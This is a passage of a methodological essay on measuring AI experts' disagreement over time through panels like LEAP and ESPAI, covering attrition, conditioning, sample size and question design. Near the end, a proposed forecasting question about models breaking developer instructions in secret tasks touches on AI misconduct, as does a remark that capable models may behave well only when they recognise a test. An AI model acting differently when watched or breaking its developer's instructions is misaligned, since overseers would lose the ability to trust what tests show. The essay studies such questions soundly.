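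*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives enough detail to calculate the share of each list that took part. The table compares these shares with the numbers in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which ran from 18 August to 15 September.

| Expert group | People on the full list | Took part from the list | Share of the list | Answered wave 2 | Fall from wave 2 to wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8% | 63 | 4.7% |
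| Economics | 773 | 66 | 9% | 60 | 1.7% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3% | 57 | 5.3% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 11% | 97 | 7.2% |

Wave 2 had responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. These figures don't match the lists exactly, because LEAP reclassified people by their current employer when they enrolled and also accepted recommended members. About 7% of the people on the lists took part, which is the nearest available equivalent to a response rate and about half of ESPAI's rate in 2023. But LEAP requires far more of its members. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and members receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy.

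People's outlook seems to have affected who joined. Experts with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents to the first wave, so they were roughly 2.4 times as likely as others to take part. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use resources to do as much good as possible, and it has funded a lot of AI safety work. The organisers counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk as having ties to it. Staff at the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, so they were about 40% as likely as others to take part.

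The organisers weight the answers to correct for both differences and report that their main conclusions don't change. This is reassuring for forecasts of electricity use or work, but it would be less so for a question about alignment, on which people with and without a professional interest in safety are more likely to disagree.

LEAP also gives its four expert groups equal weight, so computer scientists make up only a quarter of its "expert" figures. Adding LEAP's forecasts to the end of ESPAI's series would therefore introduce a composition effect even if the questions were identical.

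### How much of the variation is disagreement?

Most surveys ask each expert for one number, so they can measure how far experts differ but not how sure each one is. For many questions, LEAP asks for a central forecast, a low value that the expert thinks the true answer has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 25% chance of exceeding. The team fits a probability distribution to each person's three numbers, then pools the distributions. The variance of the pooled distribution splits into two parts, as it does for groups, with each expert treated as a group. The average of the experts' own variances measures uncertainty within individuals, and the variance of their means measures disagreement between them. Across all the questions that allowed this calculation, uncertainty made up 49% of the variation and disagreement 51%.

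On LEAP's question about work, a typical expert's own range of uncertainty was about as wide as the spread of forecasts across the group. Members forecast the share of US work hours in which people would use generative AI in 2030. The median forecast was 18%, and the middle half of the experts' central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. Each expert also gave a low and a high value, and the medians of these were 9% and 28%.

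Uncertainty and disagreement both grow as forecasts look further ahead, but disagreement grew faster on this question. For 2025, the pooled standard deviation was 5.7 points, and uncertainty made up 65% of the variance. For 2030, the standard deviation was 22 points, and uncertainty made up 53%. The standard deviation of the experts' means, which measures their disagreement, therefore rose from about 3 points to 15.

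The 51% is not a reliable measure of polarisation, because it also depends on how certain each expert is. Suppose two experts expect values of 10 and 30, each with a standard deviation of 10. Uncertainty and disagreement then each make up half of the variance. If both experts become surer and halve their standard deviations, disagreement rises to 80% of the total, although neither expected value has changed. The variance of the experts' expected values is a better measure of whether they are moving apart.

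The split also depends on the curves the team fits, especially their tails, because three numbers from the middle of the range do little to constrain them. The split applies to quantities, such as hours or electricity, but when the question is whether something will happen, each expert gives a single probability, which already expresses their uncertainty about the event. We therefore can't use LEAP's result to work out how much of the spread in ESPAI's estimates of extinction risk comes from experts who are unsure of their own numbers.

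### What changed after nine months?

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and was the first to repeat a question from wave 1. The repeated question was how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Members spread their probability over the levels, and the institute calculated each person's expected level.

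The comparison uses answers from the same 264 experts and superforecasters in both waves. The institute reports the change for the public separately.

| Group | Mean expected level, 2025 | Mean expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

People joining or leaving the group can't have caused these shifts. On average, experts and superforecasters came to expect more from AI. The institute's summary gives no median for the matched group and no standard deviation or interquartile range, so it doesn't show directly whether experts' answers moved closer together or further apart.

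There are some indirect signs of convergence. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 of a level to 0.17, because superforecasters moved further than experts did. Among the matched experts, the share who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, but people can agree on the most likely level and still disagree about how much probability to give the extremes. The gap between experts and the public widened from 0.68 to 0.81, so whether views converged depends on the groups compared.

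Individual changes varied more than the averages suggest. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If those percentages refer to the 264 matched experts and superforecasters, about 40 people raised their forecasts by more than one level and 29 lowered them by that much. Chance could produce a difference of that size, so the evidence for a general upward shift comes mainly from smaller revisions.

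Some of those revisions may not last. As with the General Social Survey panels, finding out requires a third round of answers. If LEAP asks the question again in 2027, an analyst could check whether people who raised their answers in 2026 kept them at the higher level.

### Has LEAP asked about alignment?

Answers to the repeated question are weak evidence about alignment difficulty. An expert who expects AI to cure most diseases and one who expects it to escape human control could both choose level 10. A higher forecast doesn't imply more worry either, since 57.5% of experts in the same wave expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

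Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

Asking about slow and rapid progress separately is better than asking for a single estimate of doom because it partly removes disagreement over how soon powerful AI will arrive. Two experts with different timelines can then still compare their views of the danger. But like other estimates of catastrophe, the answers depend on more than alignment. Some members expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before so many people died.

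The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of wave 9 reports no earlier answers to this question, so the wave 9 answers are only a baseline for now. Wave 10 asked about AI's benefits, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports no repeated question either.

A few LEAP questions are sensitive to who stays on the panel because members have to predict how the panel itself will vote in future. In wave 1, they estimated what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first described as the chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal objected in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the two are different. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, but so would one who sees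 a 23% chance that everybody will. The institute corrected its wording, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Wave 8 included a similar question, about whether more than half of panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Suppose that 40 out of 100 members think it does. If 25 of the 60 doubters leave, the believers become 53% of the panel without anyone changing their mind. To answer the question well, a forecaster would have to predict the panel's membership as well as the technology.

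### Who drops out?

Attrition biases a panel's results if people's reasons for leaving are related to their opinions or to how those opinions are changing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between waves 1 and 2, then by 4% between waves 2 and 3. The 23% is hard to reconcile with the other counts, because a 23% fall to 277 would mean that about 360 experts completed wave 1, but only 339 completed at least one of the first three surveys.

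If LEAP lost 4% of its experts at every monthly wave after the second, about 70 of the 277 would remain after three years. The mix of experts would also change if some groups left faster than others. Between waves 2 and 3, the number of policy experts fell by 7.2% and the number of economists by only 1.7%. If those rates continued, a panel that began with more policy experts than economists would end up with far more economists. But these rates are a poor basis for a forecast, because they reflect the loss of only about seven policy experts and one economist, some of whom may have come back.

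So far LEAP has retained its respondents better than the 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues did. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both waves 1 and 8, a number equal to 79% of the 335 who answered wave 2. Zhang and colleagues heard back from 24% of their original respondents, but they waited three years and did not contact people every month in between. LEAP also pays its members well, so the difference in retention mostly reflects regular contact and money.

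The upward shift in wave 8 probably didn't come from experts leaving LEAP. If a fifth of the experts had dropped out, they would have had to lower their forecasts by 0.8 of a level on average to cancel the rise of 0.20 among those who stayed. Attrition is a greater threat to results about disagreement. If a few experts with extreme views became more extreme and then quit, the remaining members could appear to converge even though the original group was moving apart.

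### Does being surveyed change people's answers?

Repeated questioning can also change the opinions a survey is supposed to measure, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. A question may prompt someone to read about a subject they would otherwise have ignored. People may also remember an earlier answer and stick to it, or learn which answers lead to tedious follow-up questions and stop giving those answers.

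In the US government's monthly employment survey, for example, households take part for several months. Those answering for the first time usually report higher unemployment than those who have answered before, even though the organisers select them all in the same way. Some of the difference comes from households that drop out. Surveys of consumers' expectations show a pattern closer to LEAP's problem. After their first few rounds, people tend to give lower and more confident forecasts of inflation, probably because the questions lead them to follow prices.

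AI experts already pay attention to AI, so a single question should affect them less, but LEAP asks much more of them. Members see background data, write out their reasons, and can compare their forecasts with the other members' once the institute publishes the results. As questions resolve, they also learn how accurate they were. An expert whose forecast is far from the panel's median may move towards it, which would look like convergence in the field even if experts outside the panel disagreed as much as before. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* warns that giving everyone the same information could make their forecasts less independent.

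Forecasters sometimes still disagree after seeing each other's views. In the institute's earlier tournament on existential risk, experts and superforecasters debated each other but generally didn't resolve their disagreements. LEAP has no such debates, so its members are under even less direct pressure to agree.

The public's answers provide a rough check on conditioning in wave 8. Members of the public also take the monthly surveys, but their average forecast rose by only 0.07 of a level. If answering questions about AI were enough to raise people's expectations, the public's should have risen more, unless experts respond differently to being surveyed. Progress in AI is a more natural explanation for the experts' shift, but it explains the narrowing gap between experts and superforecasters less well, because the two groups had had nine months to read each other's forecasts.

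## What would a trustworthy long-run measure of disagreement need?

ESPAI asks about alignment difficulty but does not follow the same people over time, and LEAP does the reverse. A trustworthy measure would have to ask the same people about alignment difficulty repeatedly, reach people at frontier companies, and find out what non-respondents think. Employment, health and climate surveys have used most of the necessary methods for years, so the obstacles are mainly money, access and trust.

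### Who counts as an expert?

In 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman reported on a survey of 3,146 earth scientists, 82% of whom thought human activity was a significant cause of changes in the world's average temperature. Among the 77 who specialised in climate science and published mostly on climate change, the figure was 97%. Among economic geologists, who study deposits such as ores and oil, it was 47%. The organisers could have reported near-unanimity or a nearly even split from answers to the same question by choosing whom to count.

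Krista Myers, Doran and colleagues surveyed earth scientists again ten years later. They found that 91% of all respondents and 100% of the most-published climate specialists agreed that humans are warming the planet. The specialists had been close to full agreement in 2009, so most of the convergence seems to have happened among other earth scientists, which you couldn't tell from a single percentage for all "scientists".

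AI has no clear equivalent of the climate specialists. Many alignment researchers chose their subject because they were already worried, so a survey organiser can't assume that their greater concern comes only from greater knowledge. It is safer to report several populations side by side and let readers decide whose opinion matters for their purpose.

| Population | Who belongs | Source of names |
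|---|---|---|
| Conference authors | Anyone who published at one of ESPAI's six venues in the past two years | Conference and journal records |
| Frontier technical staff | Anyone who trains, tests or secures models at a frontier company | Company staff lists |
| Alignment researchers | Anyone who spends at least half their working time on alignment | Papers, team pages and a screening question |

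The organiser should fix these rules, along with one for what counts as a "frontier company", before the first wave and reapply them in each wave. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* defines the top AI labs as those behind the 20 models that took the most computation to train, which gave ten labs. A rule like that lets a new company enter the survey without anyone judging whether it deserves to. Its staff may still shift the average, so the organiser should also publish results for the original companies alone.

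An alignment researcher at Google DeepMind who publishes at NeurIPS belongs to all three populations. This overlap is a problem only if someone combines the three into a single "expert" figure.

Organisers who struggle to recruit are tempted to loosen their rules on who qualifies. LEAP's list of industry experts grew from 561 names to 1,640 as the team looked for enough participants. The team weights its results to match the original list, which is sensible but only partly fixes the problem. Requiring a minimum number of frontier staff would also help. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts, only six of whom (7.9%) worked in industry.

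Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her ESPAI invitation, told Scientific American that the top venues for AI and ethics are not the ones the survey draws from. If she is right, the organiser should add authors from those venues as a fourth population. Mixing them into the existing list would change who answers, and later results would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

### How can a panel stay up to date?

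The US government's monthly employment survey, the Current Population Survey, uses a rotating panel. A household answers for four months in a row, takes eight months off, then answers for four more. In any month, one eighth of the households are new, three quarters also answered the month before, and half answered in the same month a year earlier. The overlap lets statisticians follow change within the same households, and the new households keep the sample from falling far behind changes in the population.

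A yearly survey of AI researchers could work similarly, with each person answering in their first, second, fifth and sixth years. Once the rotation was under way, a quarter of respondents in any year would be new. Half would have answered the year before, and half four years before. The two-year break would give people a rest and time to forget their earlier answers. Four answers per person would also help distinguish lasting changes of mind from noise, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also notes as a possible benefit of consistent panels.

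The organiser would choose the new quarter at random from the current list, which brings in people who have just joined the field. The new respondents also make it possible to test for panel conditioning, in which repeated questioning changes members' views. If first-time respondents with ten years' experience answer differently from equally experienced panel members, conditioning may be the cause, or members with particular views may have dropped out.

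For each population, the organiser should then publish three sets of results:

- Stayers' averages and spread in both waves.
- Joiners' first answers, by length of experience and previous job.
- Leavers' last answers before they left and their first answers afterwards.

Publishing only a combined figure would be risky. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) warn that standard ways of combining forecasts, such as averaging whoever answered, can create artificial jumps in the combined forecast from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters.

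A leaver here means someone who no longer belongs to the population, such as a researcher who quits a frontier company to teach. People who finish their four scheduled answers are not leavers, and losing them doesn't bias the results, because the schedule doesn't depend on their opinions. This survey would keep questioning leavers. Most surveys lose contact with them, so researchers can't tell whether worried staff are resigning or staff are becoming worried after they resign.

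To do that, the organiser has to find them. *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging* (Wagner, Leissou and colleagues) distinguishes between failing to locate people, failing to reach them, and being refused outright. AI researchers are particularly hard to locate because their work email addresses stop working when they change jobs. The organiser should therefore ask for a personal address, the name of someone who will know where they are, and whether they expect to move soon.

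In the US Health and Retirement Study, people who named such a contact had a response rate 18.5 percentage points higher than others in 2018 and 28.1 points higher in 2022. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that the contacts may not have caused the difference, since people willing to name one may also be keener to take part.

A survey can pay experts to keep participating. The Social Science Prediction Platform's forecasting panel pays members $200 for the first six months if they complete forecasts for 80% of the projects (*About the Forecasting Panel*). An AI survey could pay experts for each wave they answer and add a bonus for answering all four.

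### Which questions should stay the same?

ESPAI should keep its questions about Stuart Russell's argument because they are the only link to the 2016 survey. But respondents rate how hard the alignment problem is compared with other problems in AI, and those problems keep changing. The survey's core questions therefore need a scale whose levels mean the same thing every year.

Describing each level helps only if the descriptions are consistent. For Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated the severity of 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The top level covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues point out that these may not be equally bad, and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in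 mind. Two people who both answered 5 could therefore have disagreed, or two who agreed could have given different answers. A scale of alignment difficulty should measure one thing, such as the amount of work still to do:

> Imagine an AI system that is at least as good at AI research as the best human researchers. Starting from the alignment methods published by the end of 2026, how much more work would it take to make such a system reliably pursue what its developers intend, even when nobody is checking? Assume that 1,000 people work on this full time, using the AI tools of 2026. Divide 100 points among these answers: none; up to 3 years; 3 to 10 years; 10 to 30 years; more than 30 years; it cannot be done.

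This question would separate views about difficulty from views about how soon powerful AI will arrive or whether anyone would contain the damage. The starting point is fixed so that continued progress in alignment research would not by itself shorten the answers. If answers fell from "10 to 30 years" to "3 to 10 years" by 2032, that would mean experts had come to think the problem was easier than it had looked. But newcomers in 2032 may not know the methods of 2026, so the survey would need to describe them briefly.

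Having each expert divide points among the answers also distinguishes shared uncertainty from disagreement. Suppose every expert puts 50 points on "none" and 50 on "more than 30 years". The average is the same as if half of them put all 100 points on "none" and the other half put all 100 on "more than 30 years". The individual answers show whether the experts are all unsure or split into two confident groups.

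Nobody will find out soon who is right about the total amount of work, so the survey also needs a question with an answer that will arrive within a few years:

> In December 2028, an independent laboratory will give the most capable publicly available AI model 1,000 secret tasks that it can complete more easily by breaking one of its developer's instructions. In what percentage of tasks will it break the instruction? Give your best estimate, a low value that the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 25% chance of exceeding.

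Asking respondents to forecast how often models will misbehave in a test would show whether the camps expect different evidence. Suppose people who think alignment is hard expect 20% on average, people who think it is easy expect 2%, and the result is 3%. If the first group then rates alignment as less difficult, evidence is changing minds. If it doesn't, its view probably rests on something else, such as the belief that capable models behave well when they recognise a test. If both camps had expected 3%, the result would be unlikely to resolve any of their disagreement.

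Before using either question, the organiser should watch people answer it, since even a carefully written question can be misread. AI Impacts asks test respondents to say aloud what they think its questions mean. LEAP's organisers dropped a question about the use of AI in school lessons from their analysis because so many people had misread it.

When a question has to change, the organiser should spend one wave giving the old wording to a random half of respondents and the new wording to the other half, as AI Impacts did with its examples of safety research. With 1,000 people in each half and a standard deviation of 20 points, this would reliably detect a difference of about 2.5 points between the averages. The organiser could then adjust for the difference or start a new series.

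Respondents should also answer before they see anyone else's views. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts see each other's ratings and reasons over several rounds and can revise their own. This process can remove disagreement caused by misunderstood definitions, but people may also move towards the group's view. An organiser who wants to include discussion could record private answers first and use only those to measure the trend.

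### How many answers does it take?

Detecting a change in spread takes more people than most readers would guess. The standard error of an SD, meaning its typical error from the luck of who ends up in the sample, is roughly:

standard error of the SD = SD × √((kurtosis − 1) ÷ (4 × number of answers))

Kurtosis measures how much of the variance comes from a few extreme answers. It is 3 for a normal distribution and 9 for an exponential distribution, in which most answers are low and a few are very high. Answers about extinction look more like the exponential distribution. LEAP's first three waves had 339 experts. With that many respondents and an SD of 20 points, the standard error of the SD is about 0.8 points if the answers are normally distributed and 1.5 points if the kurtosis is 9.

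Suppose the true SD falls from 20 to 18 between two waves. The table gives the chance that a standard test at the 5% level would detect the fall, and the number of answers per wave needed to raise that chance to 80%.

| Shape of answers | Chance with two separate samples of 339 | Chance with the same 339 people twice | Answers needed, separate samples | Answers needed, same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
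| Normal | 49% | 89% | 710 | 260 |
| Heavily skewed (kurtosis 9) | 16% | 36% | 2,840 | 1,030 |

With separate samples and skewed answers, the organiser would miss the change about five times out of six. A panel would miss it less often because mostly the same people answer both waves. If the first wave happens to include unusually many people with extreme views, most of them are in the second wave too, so they have little effect on the difference between the two.

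This benefit is smaller when people's views are less stable from one wave to the next. The table uses an assumed correlation of 0.64 between a person's squared distance from the average in one wave and in the next. If answers are normally distributed, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.8 between a person's two answers.

In the rotating design, half of each wave's respondents also answered the previous wave. With skewed answers, the organiser would need about 1,940 people per wave for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, so 2,000 conference authors is a reasonable target. The other two populations are smaller, and the organiser may not realistically get more than 500 answers from each. That would be too few to reliably detect a fall from 20 to 18 in either group, but enough to detect a shift of about 3.5 points in its average.

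### Is it better to invite everyone or pay fewer people more?

AI Impacts offers $50 to every author it can reach. The table compares this with one critic's proposal to offer $100 to 4,000 of them chosen at random, under the same non-response assumptions as before (a correlation of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 20 points).

| Design | Response rate | Answers | Payments | Error from non-response | Standard error of the mean |
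|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at $50 | 15% | 2,778 | $139,000 | 2.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 4,000 people at $100, if the money works | 35% | 1,400 | $140,000 | 1.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 4,000 people at $100, if it makes no difference | 15% | 600 | $60,000 | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |

The critic's proposal looks better for estimating average opinion in a single year. This is true even if the extra money makes no difference, because the survey would then cost less than half as much and be only slightly less accurate. But 600 answers would be far too few to track the spread of opinion, and when non-response bias stays constant between years, the number of answers matters more for measuring a trend.

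Grace replied to the critic that her team had already tried $100 and, if anything, the response rate fell. This is a serious objection, though it would be surprising if more money put people off. AI Impacts suggests in its FAQ paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect. The organiser could offer random groups $50, $100 and $250 in the first wave, then use whichever amount works best. It could also divide the list into random batches and follow up with everyone in one batch before starting the next, stopping once it has 2,000 answers. At a 35% response rate, that would take about 5,700 invitations.

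Even a 35% response rate leaves most people silent. The organiser should therefore pick, say, 300 of the 3,700 non-respondents at random and try much harder to reach them, with phone calls, an introduction from a colleague, $250 and a version of the survey that takes two minutes. If 180 of them answered, each would stand for about 20 non-respondents. Suppose the original respondents put a risk at 12% on average and these 180 people put it at 8%. The estimate for everyone invited would be:

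35% × 12 + 65% × 8 = 9.4%

The margin of error would be about 2 points either way. This is wider than the margin the organiser would get by ignoring non-respondents, but it would better reflect the real uncertainty. The organiser would still know nothing about the 120 people who refused twice. They represent 26% of everyone invited, whereas the share who hadn't answered before the follow-up was 65%. Müller and Bostrom got answers from only three of the 28 people they pursued, so budgeting for repeated follow-up matters more here than a long questionnaire.

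### Did a person write the answer?

Researchers increasingly hand routine online tasks to AI agents, and answering a survey is an obvious task to hand over. Buskirk (2026) lists "respondent" among the roles AI is taking on in survey panels, alongside interviewer, designer and analyst.

Questionnaires completed by AI agents could distort a measure of disagreement more than an average, because copies of the same model tend to give similar answers. Suppose AI agents complete a fifth of the questionnaires, with the same average as the human respondents but an SD of only 3 points. If the human SD is 20, the SD for the whole sample would be 17.9, even if no expert had changed their mind. The survey is supposed to detect falls of that size.

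Software that claims to recognise AI-written text makes mistakes, and many honest people use AI to polish their English, so it would be better to combine several checks. The organiser could ask respondents how they used AI and promise that their answer won't affect their pay. It could also run the questionnaire through the leading models each year, look for clusters of submitted answers that closely match the output, and call a random 5% of respondents to go over one or two answers. Prizes for well-written explanations, which LEAP offers, may tempt people to have a model write them, so a flat payment seems safer.

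### Will people at AI companies answer honestly?

Public statements are a poor guide to what senior staff believe. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, writes that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear. This is one former employee's account, but it is a good reason not to rely on statements people make under their own names. At a company whose leaders talk a lot about danger, staff could also feel pressure to sound more worried than they are.

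A panel can't be completely anonymous, because someone has to link each person's answers over time. An outside body such as a university could hold the names and payment details, and give the analysts each set of answers labelled only with a code number. The organiser should publish no figures for groups of fewer than about 20 people, since colleagues might recognise the only alignment researcher at a small company. If companies supply the staff lists, the organiser should choose whom to invite, and the company should never learn who answered.

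The organiser can give people deniability on the most sensitive questions. Each respondent privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can then infer a person's opinion from a "yes". If 65% say "yes", about 50 points of that come from the coin, and the true share is 15 ÷ 50, or 30%. The method needs about four times as many respondents for the same precision, so it is best used on a random part of the sample, for one or two questions, to check whether company staff answer differently when they feel safer.

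Who runs a survey may also affect who answers it. O'Donovan and colleagues describe ESPAI as part of a series by an organisation focused on existential risk, and present their own results as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. LEAP had support from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, and people with ties to effective altruism were more likely than others to join. This does not show that any team distorted its results, but sceptical and worried researchers could each find a reason to ignore one of the invitations.

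Two teams with opposing reputations could run the survey together, agree on the questions and analysis in advance, and each sign the invitations to a random half of the list. Any gap between the two halves' answers would measure how much the organiser's name matters. The work would be slow and the teams would probably argue, but critics on either side would find it harder to dismiss the results.

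### What would it cost, and how close are the existing surveys?

Payments would total roughly $450,000 per wave: $200,000 for 2,000 conference authors at $100, $100,000 for 500 frontier staff at $200, $50,000 for 500 alignment researchers at $100, and $100,000 for about 400 follow-up answers across the three groups. Salaries and loyalty bonuses would be extra. Frontier staff earn so much that $200 may not interest them, and permission to answer during working hours might be a stronger incentive. For comparison, LEAP would pay the 277 experts who answered its second wave about $554,000 a year if they all completed every survey. An organiser with half the money should run the survey every two years instead of halving the sample.

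None of the three existing surveys comes close to meeting all these requirements, but their organisers designed them for other purposes.

| Requirement | ESPAI | LEAP | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, stable rule for who belongs | Partly: clear, but the venues changed in 2023 | Partly: clear, but the lists grew during recruitment | Partly: clear, but used only once |
| Good coverage of frontier company staff | No: only those who publish | Partly: invites them, but few join | No: only those who post papers |
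| Follows the same people | No, apart from some people contacted again in 2022 | Yes | No |
| Brings in newcomers at random | Yes: a new list each round | No: a standing panel | No: one wave |
| Repeats questions on alignment difficulty | Yes, though relative to other AI problems | No | No: one open question on worries |
| Checks non-respondents | Partly: compares traits such as employer | Partly: compares traits, including ties to effective altruism | No: acknowledges self-selection |
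| Enough answers to detect a fall in SD from 20 to 18 | Nearly, at the size of the 2023 round | Only if answers are close to normal | Yes, if someone repeats it |

The cheapest improvements would build on existing surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute could add a question about alignment difficulty to one of LEAP's monthly surveys and repeat it every year. AI Impacts could ask ESPAI's respondents for permission to contact them again, and spend part of its next budget on following up with a few hundred non-respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't pay respondents and sent only two reminders, so offering even a modest payment in a second wave would show how much their results depend on who was willing to answer for free.
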